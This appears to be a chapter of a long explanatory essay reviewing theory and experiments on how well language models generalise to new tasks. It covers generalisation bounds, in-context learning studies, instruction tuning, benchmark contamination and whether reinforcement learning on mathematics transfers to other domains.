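Researchers calculating generalisation bounds for language models had previously counted each document as one example. This left so few examples that the bounds worked only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. Using 1.2 trillion tokens, they showed that LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, predicts the next token wrongly at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

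The result has two limitations. It applies to a version of the model with its weights rounded to two bits each, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a bound may not hold for the original model. More seriously, it bounds the average error only if the next token after each passage in the dataset were drawn again, so it does not cover new passages.

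The 70-billion-parameter version predicts text better, but Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee only 58.3% for it because its compressed file is much larger. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grows with their size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Its bound improves as models grow, because larger models have losses that vary less from token to token, and rounding their weights reduces their accuracy less.

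In the worked example, the training loss is about 2 and the guaranteed loss on new tokens is at most about 3.8, while guessing among 50,000 tokens would give about 11. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about one in 7 on the training tokens, at least about one in 45 on new tokens, and one in 50,000 for guessing. The guarantee is real but loose, and it is likewise restricted to known passages.

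Much of the newest theory measures a trained network's complexity by examining its internals. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculate it from the features that each layer has learned. For fully connected networks, a basic type, their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those based on network size. For a real language model, a bound can still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives GPT-2 Small a bound of 14.84 bits per token, only slightly below the 15.62 of random guessing, while the model's measured loss is 7.37.

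*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) addresses how a network can memorise noise in its training data and still predict well on new examples. It separates a "signal channel", through which fitting the training examples also changes the answers to new ones, from a "reservoir". The reservoir has no effect on any test set, so noise memorised there can't spoil a prediction. According to the theory, training tends to keep noise out of the signal channel because random label errors push the weights in varying directions from batch to batch, while real patterns keep pushing them the same way.

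### Whether neural networks are a special case

Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and a co-author of several of these bounds, argues that none of this behaviour is unique to deep learning. His simplest example is a curve built from the powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰, with a penalty that grows for higher powers. If the data follow a simple pattern, the curve uses low powers and predicts well. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and passes through every point, as Zhang's networks did. Wilson also reproduces double descent with a linear model. In his view, a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions is enough to produce this behaviour, and the mathematics for this has existed for decades.

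He adds that gradient descent is not essential either. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew sets of weights at random until one fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This would make sense if most of the weights that fit the data generalise well. Random drawing could not find the weights of a language model.

According to Wilson, neural networks stand out for how well they learn which cases are alike. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, yet a network that has learned to estimate the angle will give them similar internal representations. He considers this ability necessary for predictions far from the training data, and says it is not entirely clear why networks acquire it so efficiently. This is the more important gap in the theory for the question of whether AI can do new tasks.

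Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that simplicity explains as much as Wilson thinks. How simple a rule is depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can make a long rule short. Counting parameters is no more objective. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, but adjusting α can split any number of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

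The bounds are still valid, because anyone can compress a trained model and calculate its margin. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the bounds certify a particular network after training and don't explain why compressible models fit photographs and text so well. Any theorem about learning that explained this would have to assume something about photographs and text.

### What theory can say about new tasks

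The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, shows why such an assumption is unavoidable. Every learning method gets exactly half of unseen yes-or-no cases right when its results are averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases. This is because for each labelling under which a method answers an unseen case correctly, there is an equally weighted one under which it answers wrongly. Many researchers have concluded that every kind of problem needs its own specialised learner.

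Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all of the labellings in this average have no pattern, whereas real data are highly compressible. To show how much structure different problems share, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged them as images, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. Compression bounds guaranteed that these networks would generalise, and accounted for most of their accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one learning method from working on a great many tasks. However, each network learned from examples in the same table it had to predict, so the experiment doesn't show that training on photographs helps to predict airline delays.

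To get from one task to another, theory has to compare distributions. Shai Ben-David and colleagues did this in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For any rule in H,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + D + λ

D is a distance between the old and new distributions. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new ones, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules. λ is the lowest sum of error rates, on old cases plus new cases, that any single rule in H can achieve. If a filter gets 1% of Graham's mail wrong, D between his mail and a florist's is 15 percentage points, and λ is 2 points, then the filter will get at most 18% of the florist's mail wrong.

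A developer can estimate D from the florist's mail without labels. λ covers changes in the right answers. If the florist wants the very newsletters that Graham threw out, no rule suits them both, and λ is large however similar the mail looks. The developer needs labelled examples from the florist to find this out. The bound also has a familiar problem with large networks, which are so flexible that some pair of rules they can represent will agree on nearly all the old cases and disagree on nearly all the new ones. This pushes D towards 100%.

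A preference for simplicity can do harm when the data distribution changes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. A shortcut relies on superficial features of the training data and passes held-out tests without capturing the concept. Graham's filter used such a shortcut when it treated the word "Lisp" as a sign that an email was not spam.

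Training on many tasks is more promising. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), the online edition of work that began in the 1990s, assumes that tasks are drawn at random from an "environment" of related tasks, just as examples are drawn from a distribution. His *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) uses handwriting as an example. Recognising each character is a separate task, but one way of preprocessing the pen strokes can serve them all. Baxter proved that a shared starting point that works on enough tasks from an environment will also work well for learning new tasks from it.

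Learning tasks together also reduces the number of examples needed for each one. According to *Learning Model Bias* (2019), a learner that tackles n tasks together needs a number of examples per task that grows at most in proportion to a + b/n. Here b reflects the examples needed to learn what the tasks have in common, and a reflects those still needed for each task individually. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a + b/n falls from 10,100 for a single task to 200 for a hundred tasks and 101 for ten thousand.

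Baxter's theorem is a helpful analogy for a language model, in which pre-training covers b and a few examples in the prompt cover a. The theorem doesn't apply as it stands, because text from the web is not a random sample from any defined pool of tasks, and nobody can say whether running a company belongs to the pool. Even with unlimited training tasks, a new task still needs its own a examples, and the chief executive's job offers very few.

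The theory is still reassuring for many jobs. If a company processes a million invoices a year and next year's resemble this year's, a model's score on held-out invoices is a reliable guide to how well it will do, even if the model is huge. Baxter's result extends this to new tasks, provided that they come from the same pool as the training tasks and come with a few examples of their own. For a job unlike the training tasks, the guarantees depend on how different the job is, whether any one rule could work for both it and the old tasks, or whether it belongs to the pool at all, and nobody knows these things in advance.

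Machines may succeed at such jobs even without a guarantee. Zhang's networks classified most new photographs correctly, although the classical bound was vacuous for them. But the argument about overtaking people depends on the value of c, the share of a general improvement that reaches a particular job. Researchers can't derive that value from theory, so they have to measure it, for instance by varying how many tasks a model trains on and testing it on tasks it wasn't trained on.

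## Controlled experiments on models trained on many tasks

Researchers can measure how far training carries over to new tasks most easily in small models that they train from scratch. If they generate the training data with a program, they know every task in it and can generate others that are certainly new to the model.

### Learning a function from the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer only on arithmetic, with no text. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, predict what comes next in a sequence and can use everything earlier in the sequence to do so. This one had 9.5 million parameters and had to work out linear functions, which multiply each input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results.

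Each training sequence used a new function, with 20 coefficients drawn at random. The program drew random inputs, calculated the outputs, and listed each input followed by its output. The transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it, and gradient descent adjusted its weights to reduce the squared error. Remembering old answers was of little use because the coefficients changed with every sequence, but a method for working them out from examples would help every time.

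A function of two inputs shows what such a method has to do. Suppose the hidden function is 3a + 2b, and the model must predict its value for a = 2 and b = 1. Before seeing any examples, its best guess is 0, because the coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive. In the first example, a = 1 and b = 1 give the output 5, so the coefficients must add up to 5. The best guess is then 2.5 for each, which gives a prediction of 7.5. In the second example, a = 1 and b = −1 give the output 1, so the first coefficient must be 1 more than the second. The coefficients are therefore 3 and 2, which give the correct prediction, 8.

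With 20 inputs, 20 examples are needed to determine the coefficients, after which least squares, the standard statistical method, predicts every output exactly. On functions it had never seen, the trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Its weights stayed fixed during these tests, so whatever it learned about a function came from the calculations it performed while reading the prompt.

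Memorising the training functions can't explain this result. The transformer was trained on 32 million functions, and answering with the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a version on only 10,000 functions, for which the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, and it did nearly as well as the first.

The transformer had learned a method that worked on new functions, but unlike least squares, which works on numbers of any size, it worked well only on inputs of roughly the size it had trained on. Tripling the coefficients raised the error after 40 examples to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58.

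The same method worked for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Given 100 examples from a tree it had not seen, a transformer trained on other trees had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers simplified its inputs. The transformer had an advantage because it had been trained on trees from the same random generator. A model may learn a new task quickly because it has already learned what tasks of that kind tend to look like.

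### How many training tasks are enough

Garg's main model was given a new function every time, whereas real training data contain a limited number of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, therefore trained transformers on a fixed set of linear functions and varied the number of functions from a handful to about a million. Each function had eight coefficients, each prompt contained up to 16 examples, and the outputs included random noise.

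They compared the transformer's answers with those of two ideal predictors. One is based on the assumption that only the training functions are possible. It averages their answers, giving most weight to the functions that best fit the examples. The other is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise and treats any set of coefficients as possible.

Suppose the only training functions are y = x and y = 2x, and the prompt comes from a new function, y = 3x. The first example is x = 1, y = 3. At the experiment's noise level, the predictor restricted to known functions puts more than 99% of its weight on y = 2x and predicts about 4 for x = 2. Further examples increase that weight, so it never reaches the correct answer, 6. Ridge regression predicts 4.8 after this one example and 5.9 after ten like it.

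With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the predictor restricted to known functions, doing very well on those and badly on new ones. With 1,024, it did better on new functions than that predictor, but not as well as ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression, even on functions halfway between two training functions.

Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold in this seemingly gradual change, between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, by training for longer on the same set. Below the threshold, extra training made the model rely more on the functions it knew and perform worse on new ones. Above it, the model got better at new functions with extra training, even though no training functions had been added. More data therefore helps with new tasks only if the data are varied enough.

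Oddly, above the threshold the model fails to minimise its training loss. It could get a lower loss by memorising the list of functions, because knowing which functions are on the list improves predictions for them. Lack of training time doesn't seem to explain this, since the threshold stayed where it was when the researchers trained smaller models four times as long. Poor memory is not the whole explanation either, because a predictor with a deliberately blurred memory of the list did worse on new functions than the transformer. The preference for simple solutions that Mingard and colleagues measured may be part of the explanation, since storing 32,768 functions takes 262,144 numbers, while ridge regression is one short procedure.

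The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was roughly 16,000 training tasks for functions with eight coefficients, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, so it only doubled when the number of coefficients doubled, while the range of possible functions grows exponentially. If real tasks behaved the same way, a model could learn to handle a huge variety of them from a modest sample.

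Nobody knows whether they do. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to divide web text into tasks, let alone count them. They also drew their new functions from the same random source as the training functions, as Baxter's theorem assumes. Every test used another linear function, so the experiments did not measure whether the model could learn a kind of function it had not practised.

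Researchers have proposed several accounts of what happens inside the network. One is that it searches for the trained task that best fits the prompt. Below the threshold, this describes the small transformers well. Another is that the layers imitate gradient descent. Given the example x = 1, y = 3, suppose a calculation starts with a coefficient of 0 and removes half of the remaining error at each step. The coefficient becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.63. Successive layers could produce these values while the network's weights stay the same. Raventós and colleagues note that researchers have written down weights that would make a transformer do this, but showing that trained transformers match them would take more experiments.

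There is also evidence for a simpler mechanism based on copying. An "induction head" is a circuit that finds an earlier pattern similar to the current one and repeats what came next, which is useful in a prompt that lists French words with their English translations. Garg and colleagues found that the loss of some models stayed flat for a long time during training, then dropped sharply. They note that another team saw a similar jump in a language model's in-context learning and attributed it to induction heads forming.

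### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI did not train GPT-2 on a list of tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) expected a model that predicts varied text to learn tasks from demonstrations that people had included by accident. One web page in their training data, for example, quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and likes the French "parfum" somewhat better. Knowing how to translate helps a model predict the word "parfum" in such a passage.

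Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages and tested it without adjusting its weights for any task. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. The summaries were only just better than three random sentences from the article, but they were clearly worse without the cue, so a few characters were enough to bring out a particular skill. At answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale where people score 89. This matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task. Its translations from French scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. The researchers considered GPT-2 far from usable in practice.

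GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. They invented some of the tasks themselves, choosing ones that seemed unlikely to appear on the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

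| Task | No example | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

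Examples added only 7 percentage points on trivia, because they can show the form of an answer but can't supply the facts. On removing symbols, examples added 59 points. Brown and colleagues took that gain as a sign that the model was learning such tasks from the prompt, though they could not be certain that none had appeared in training. The letter puzzles were also harder than they look, because GPT-3 received text as tokens that were often whole words and had to work out the spelling indirectly.

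Larger models were much better at arithmetic. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80% of three-digit sums right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums and less than a tenth of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 also used invented words sensibly after a single definition. When the prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other and then went out for ice cream.

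### Holding out whole families of tasks

GPT-3 did better with examples than without, perhaps because an instruction alone looks unlike most web text. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google, 2021) tested whether training a model to follow instructions on some kinds of task helped it follow them on kinds left out of that training. The researchers started with a pre-trained model of 137 billion parameters. They collected 62 datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

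They then held out each cluster in turn, trained the model on the others, and tested it on the held-out cluster. When testing on natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they also left the paraphrase datasets out of training, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar. This is much stricter than holding out some questions from a dataset and training on the rest.

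The resulting models, called FLAN, did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt, although GPT-3 was larger. FLAN also beat the model it started from on most datasets. Its average score on held-out clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, and had not levelled off at seven. The sentiment datasets, however, added almost nothing. The overall trend is in the same direction as Raventós's result, which used functions instead of language tasks.

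The improvement probably came more from understanding the request than from new skill at the task. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on the same datasets without written instructions, it performed substantially worse on held-out tasks. FLAN also did better than the original model on only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks that only required completing a sentence, which the original model had already learned to do.

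The benefit also depended on model size. The same kind of training made models with 68 and 137 billion parameters better at held-out tasks and made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity. So the share of training that carries over (c in the worked example about people and machines) depends on the size of the model as well as on how alike two tasks are. It can be negative for one model and positive for a larger one trained on the same data.

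A second team reached a similar result with a different model, T0. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) compares T0 with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on many tasks. T0 did better on every dataset from four kinds of task left out of its training. It also matched or beat all versions of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Versions of T0 trained on more datasets did better still in most cases.

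Training on instructions has since become a normal part of making a chatbot, as in the supervised fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3. The success of this training makes the experiment harder to repeat on current products, because a developer who trains on every available kind of task has no task families left to hold out.

### Combining skills

A job usually requires several skills at once, and a model can have each of them and still fail to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with exercises on data structures, the ways programs organise information. In a single-step exercise, the model might get the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert a 4 at position 2. Positions are counted from 0, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined exercise might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting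 a 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained one copy only on single steps and another only on exercises that combined steps. Training on single steps often improved results on single steps but helped little or not at all with combinations. Training on combinations substantially improved results on combinations, and that copy generally did about as well on single steps as the copy trained only on single steps. Two models from other developers showed the same pattern.

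Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 30-step chain right only about 55% of the time. He and colleagues prove that the chance of failing a combined task is at most the single-step error rate multiplied by a factor that is never smaller than the number of steps. The factor grows when combined tasks lead to situations that are rare in single-step training, such as applying a deletion to the result of several insertions.

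Some combined tasks also require decisions that never come up in single steps. In the hardest exercises, the model had to split a list into parts, work on the parts separately, and merge the results. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the individual steps. But as the lists got longer, the version trained on single steps fell to almost zero on the whole task, and even the version trained on combinations declined sharply.

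He and colleagues also tested tasks that required a skill missing from training. After practising on binary search trees, which arrange numbers so that smaller ones go to the left and larger ones to the right, the model had to build a similar tree for points with two coordinates, which required the new step of dividing the points along one of the coordinates. The gain was small, and training directly on the new task helped much more. Gains were also modest when they presented a familiar exercise as a story about patients phoning to book appointments.

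These results come from 30 training steps on a small model, so they don't show what a much larger model could combine after broader training. He and colleagues cite studies in which models did handle unseen combinations, given enough data, enough size and good coverage of the possibilities, but also one which found that coverage is not always enough. A company therefore can't assume that an AI that has passed a test of each part of a job can do the whole job. In a trial with real software tools, practice at single tool calls also carried over poorly to requests that needed several.

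An even lower figure comes from a medical study, but it measures something else. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give the official identifiers of terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. The identifier for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. They trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on 400 others. The model learned to identify only 5.8% of the unseen terms it had not already known, even counting every term it got right after any of the 20 rounds of training.

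The model was more likely to succeed on terms for which it had latent knowledge, meaning that it gave the right identifier at least once when the researchers asked 50 times before training, with some randomness in the answers. Training seems to have made the model better at recalling some of these identifiers. It could do little else, because the codes are largely arbitrary, and neither a model nor a person could work out the number for "mitochondrion" from knowing that "nucleus" is GO:0005634. The study is therefore weak evidence about recombining skills, but it does show that an improvement on unseen items can come from recall.

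### Whether the new tasks were really new

The main objection to the results on large language models is that the "new" tasks may have been in the training text. Researchers usually check for this by searching for shared runs of words, such as 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive words. Radford and colleagues looked up the 8-grams from several common test sets in GPT-2's training text and found an average of 3.2% of them there. The test sets shared more with their own training sets, an average of 5.9%.

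Radford and colleagues also checked whether the overlap raised GPT-2's scores. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% when they removed every example with any overlap. On questions about news articles, it scored about 3 points higher when the article had been in its training text. The questions themselves can't have been in the training text, because they were published after the researchers had stopped collecting pages.

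Brown and colleagues had planned to delete text that overlapped with the benchmarks before training GPT-3, but a bug left some of it in, and training again would have cost too much. They made a "clean" version of each benchmark by removing every question that shared a sequence of 13 words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. This removed more than half the questions from a quarter of the benchmarks. On most benchmarks, GPT-3 scored about the same on the clean version as on the original.

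One exception was a test of everyday physical common sense, on which the clean score was 3 percentage points lower. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so the removed questions may have been easier. For three reading tests, the search flagged over 90% of the questions. In every case Brown and colleagues inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the question and answer.

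Searches of this kind find only matching words, so they miss translated or reworded copies of a question and flag harmless quotations. A better test is to alter a published question. Suppose a problem asks for the speed of a train that covers 60 miles in two hours, which is 30 miles an hour. Changing the distance to 90 miles makes the answer 45, but a model that has only memorised the original will still answer 30. Researchers can also write new questions after the training text was collected, or have a program generate them.

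A program generated the arithmetic problems used to test GPT-3. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text, they found 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as not carrying a 1. Even so, training data can prepare a model for a task without containing the exact problems. Garg and colleagues cite work by Razeghi and others, who found that language models did better at numerical problems whose terms were more common in their training text. They also cite work by Min and others, who found that examples in the prompt helped with some tasks even when the answers in them were chosen at random. The model can't have learned the task from random answers, so in those cases the prompt probably triggered an ability it already had.

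The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on small transformers, because the researchers generated all the training functions themselves. It is also weak against FLAN and T0. Each was compared with a model pre-trained on the same text, so leaked answers can't easily explain why only the instruction-trained model improved. Instruction training might have made memorised answers easier to retrieve, but that wouldn't explain why training without the instructions worked so much worse.

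The objection is strongest against the claim that GPT-2 and GPT-3 did kinds of tasks that were absent from their training. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove all non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, and were surprised that it could translate at all. They then found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, some of it next to an English translation, so GPT-2 had examples of translation to learn from even though nobody had set out to teach it the task.

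For many jobs, this distinction doesn't matter. A company that wants letters translated has no reason to care whether the model learned from a textbook or from stray remarks about perfume. The distinction does matter for jobs that leave few such examples to learn from, like the chief executive's, because most of the reasoning behind her decisions isn't public.

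## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning carries over to other domains

Much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics and programming. Most jobs have no such check, since a program can't mark a lawyer's advice or a chief executive's decision to sell a division. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at law, developers can improve it at jobs they have no way to score. If it doesn't, they will need training tasks for each profession, as Hugh-Jones expects.

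Most experiments on this question use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each problem several times and training compares the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the right attempts and less likely to produce that of the wrong ones. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 5%, this happens with about two-thirds of problems, so the method works best on tasks that the model can already do some of the time.

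### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models that had gone through reinforcement learning with the models their developers had started from. Across 16 benchmarks, the 18 models scored on average 2.87 percentage points higher than their starting models in the domains they had trained on and 3.19 points lower in other domains.

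Results varied widely around the averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while its 14-billion-parameter relative gained 25 points in programming and 24 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, so the averages partly reflect weak training runs. Some scores measure something other than reasoning. PubMedQA asks medical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score about 33%. A finance model scored 1.28% on it and the model it came from scored 3.26%, almost certainly because the scoring program could not read most of their answers.

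Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. Training on mathematics also helped with code, and training on other subjects also helped with mathematics. But all three copies got worse at questions on law, finance and medicine, even the one trained on other subjects.

Their explanation is that mathematics and code both require reasoning in fixed logical steps, while questions about law or medicine require interpretation and have less in common with one another. A model this small also stores few facts about law, which may matter because practice at algebra can't supply them. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, so about a fifth of the gain carried over.

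### Imitating answers and practising

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by practising, carried their gains over to other domains better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which learn by imitating worked solutions. This held across model sizes and families.

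To compare the two methods directly, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The other generated its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. The table gives the two copies' scores in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
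|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that learned by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions. The final version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published in 2026, traces the difference to whether the model learns from its own attempts (on-policy training) or from text produced elsewhere (off-policy training). On-policy training transferred better even when it was supervised, so the reward was not the decisive factor. A plausible reason is that a model that imitates another has to change its whole manner of writing, including habits unrelated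 to getting the right answer.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training had moved the model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the distance was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most damage, the distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. This distance therefore can't fully explain the forgetting.

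Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested separate skills, such as calculating, listing every case and spotting errors. Reinforcement learning kept the skills in balance, while imitation improved some and left others worse than before training. Neither method transferred much to tasks without reasoning, so reinforcement learning's advantage there may come more from avoiding damage than from teaching anything new.

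### The model's starting point

The same training can have opposite effects on different models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Training the models to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The solutions were probably closer to how Qwen already wrote than to how Gemma did.

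The Qwen model had only been pre-trained, while the Gemma model had also been trained to follow instructions. A model with only pre-training may fail a test because it does not answer in the required format, and almost any further training can fix that.

This complicates the results of *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

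| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

In these experiments, logic training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training improved its logic only a little. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training, but little about these logic problems and puzzles. They suggest that any reasoning practice could therefore bring out its mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer depends heavily on the training domain, and proposes using estimates of transfer to choose what a model practises next.

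The science column is weaker evidence of carry-over than it looks. The test offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25% on average. The model scored about 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it. Since the later score is still worse than guessing, the gain doesn't show that the model learned any science from mathematics.

Measured gains in mathematics also depend on how researchers test the model before training. This same model started at about 40% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, in the study by Yang and colleagues, 26% in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) and 71.6% in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 77% in Shi's study and 79.8% in Yin's. The apparent gains were therefore 51 and 8 points, although the trained models were about equally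 good. The starting scores probably differed because the researchers prompted the untrained model or read its answers in different ways.

Some of the gain is a real improvement in reasoning. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. After the mathematics training, the model's reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%.

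### Practice on tasks without a check

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a model needs tasks with checkable answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, and a reward model scored its replies. This separate model was trained on people's choices between answers to predict which reply they would prefer, and it scores replies without a correct answer to compare them with.

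The two copies scored almost the same in mathematics (79.8% and 79.2% on MATH500) and programming (82.9% and 82.3%), but they differed greatly in conversation. On a test that measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to a reference reply, the untrained model won 4.3% of the time, the copy trained on mathematics 29.9% and the copy trained on open-ended requests 61.2%. Training on more checkable problems did not close this gap. A model that another team had trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects won only 30.3% of the time.

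The judge was itself a language model, so a copy trained to get high scores from one automatic judge may have learned partly what such judges rate highly. However, the copy kept a clear lead on a second conversation test after a correction for length and formatting.

A reward model can therefore replace a program that checks answers, at least for jobs in which people can recognise good work. It is much less useful for training an AI to do a chief executive's job, because people can't tell from reading a plan how it will turn out in five years, and a model trained on their preferences has no better information.

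### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Most jobs involve a series of actions, each depending on the result of the last. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five simulated environments, including an online shop, a household and a crafting game. Learning carried over very well within an environment. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

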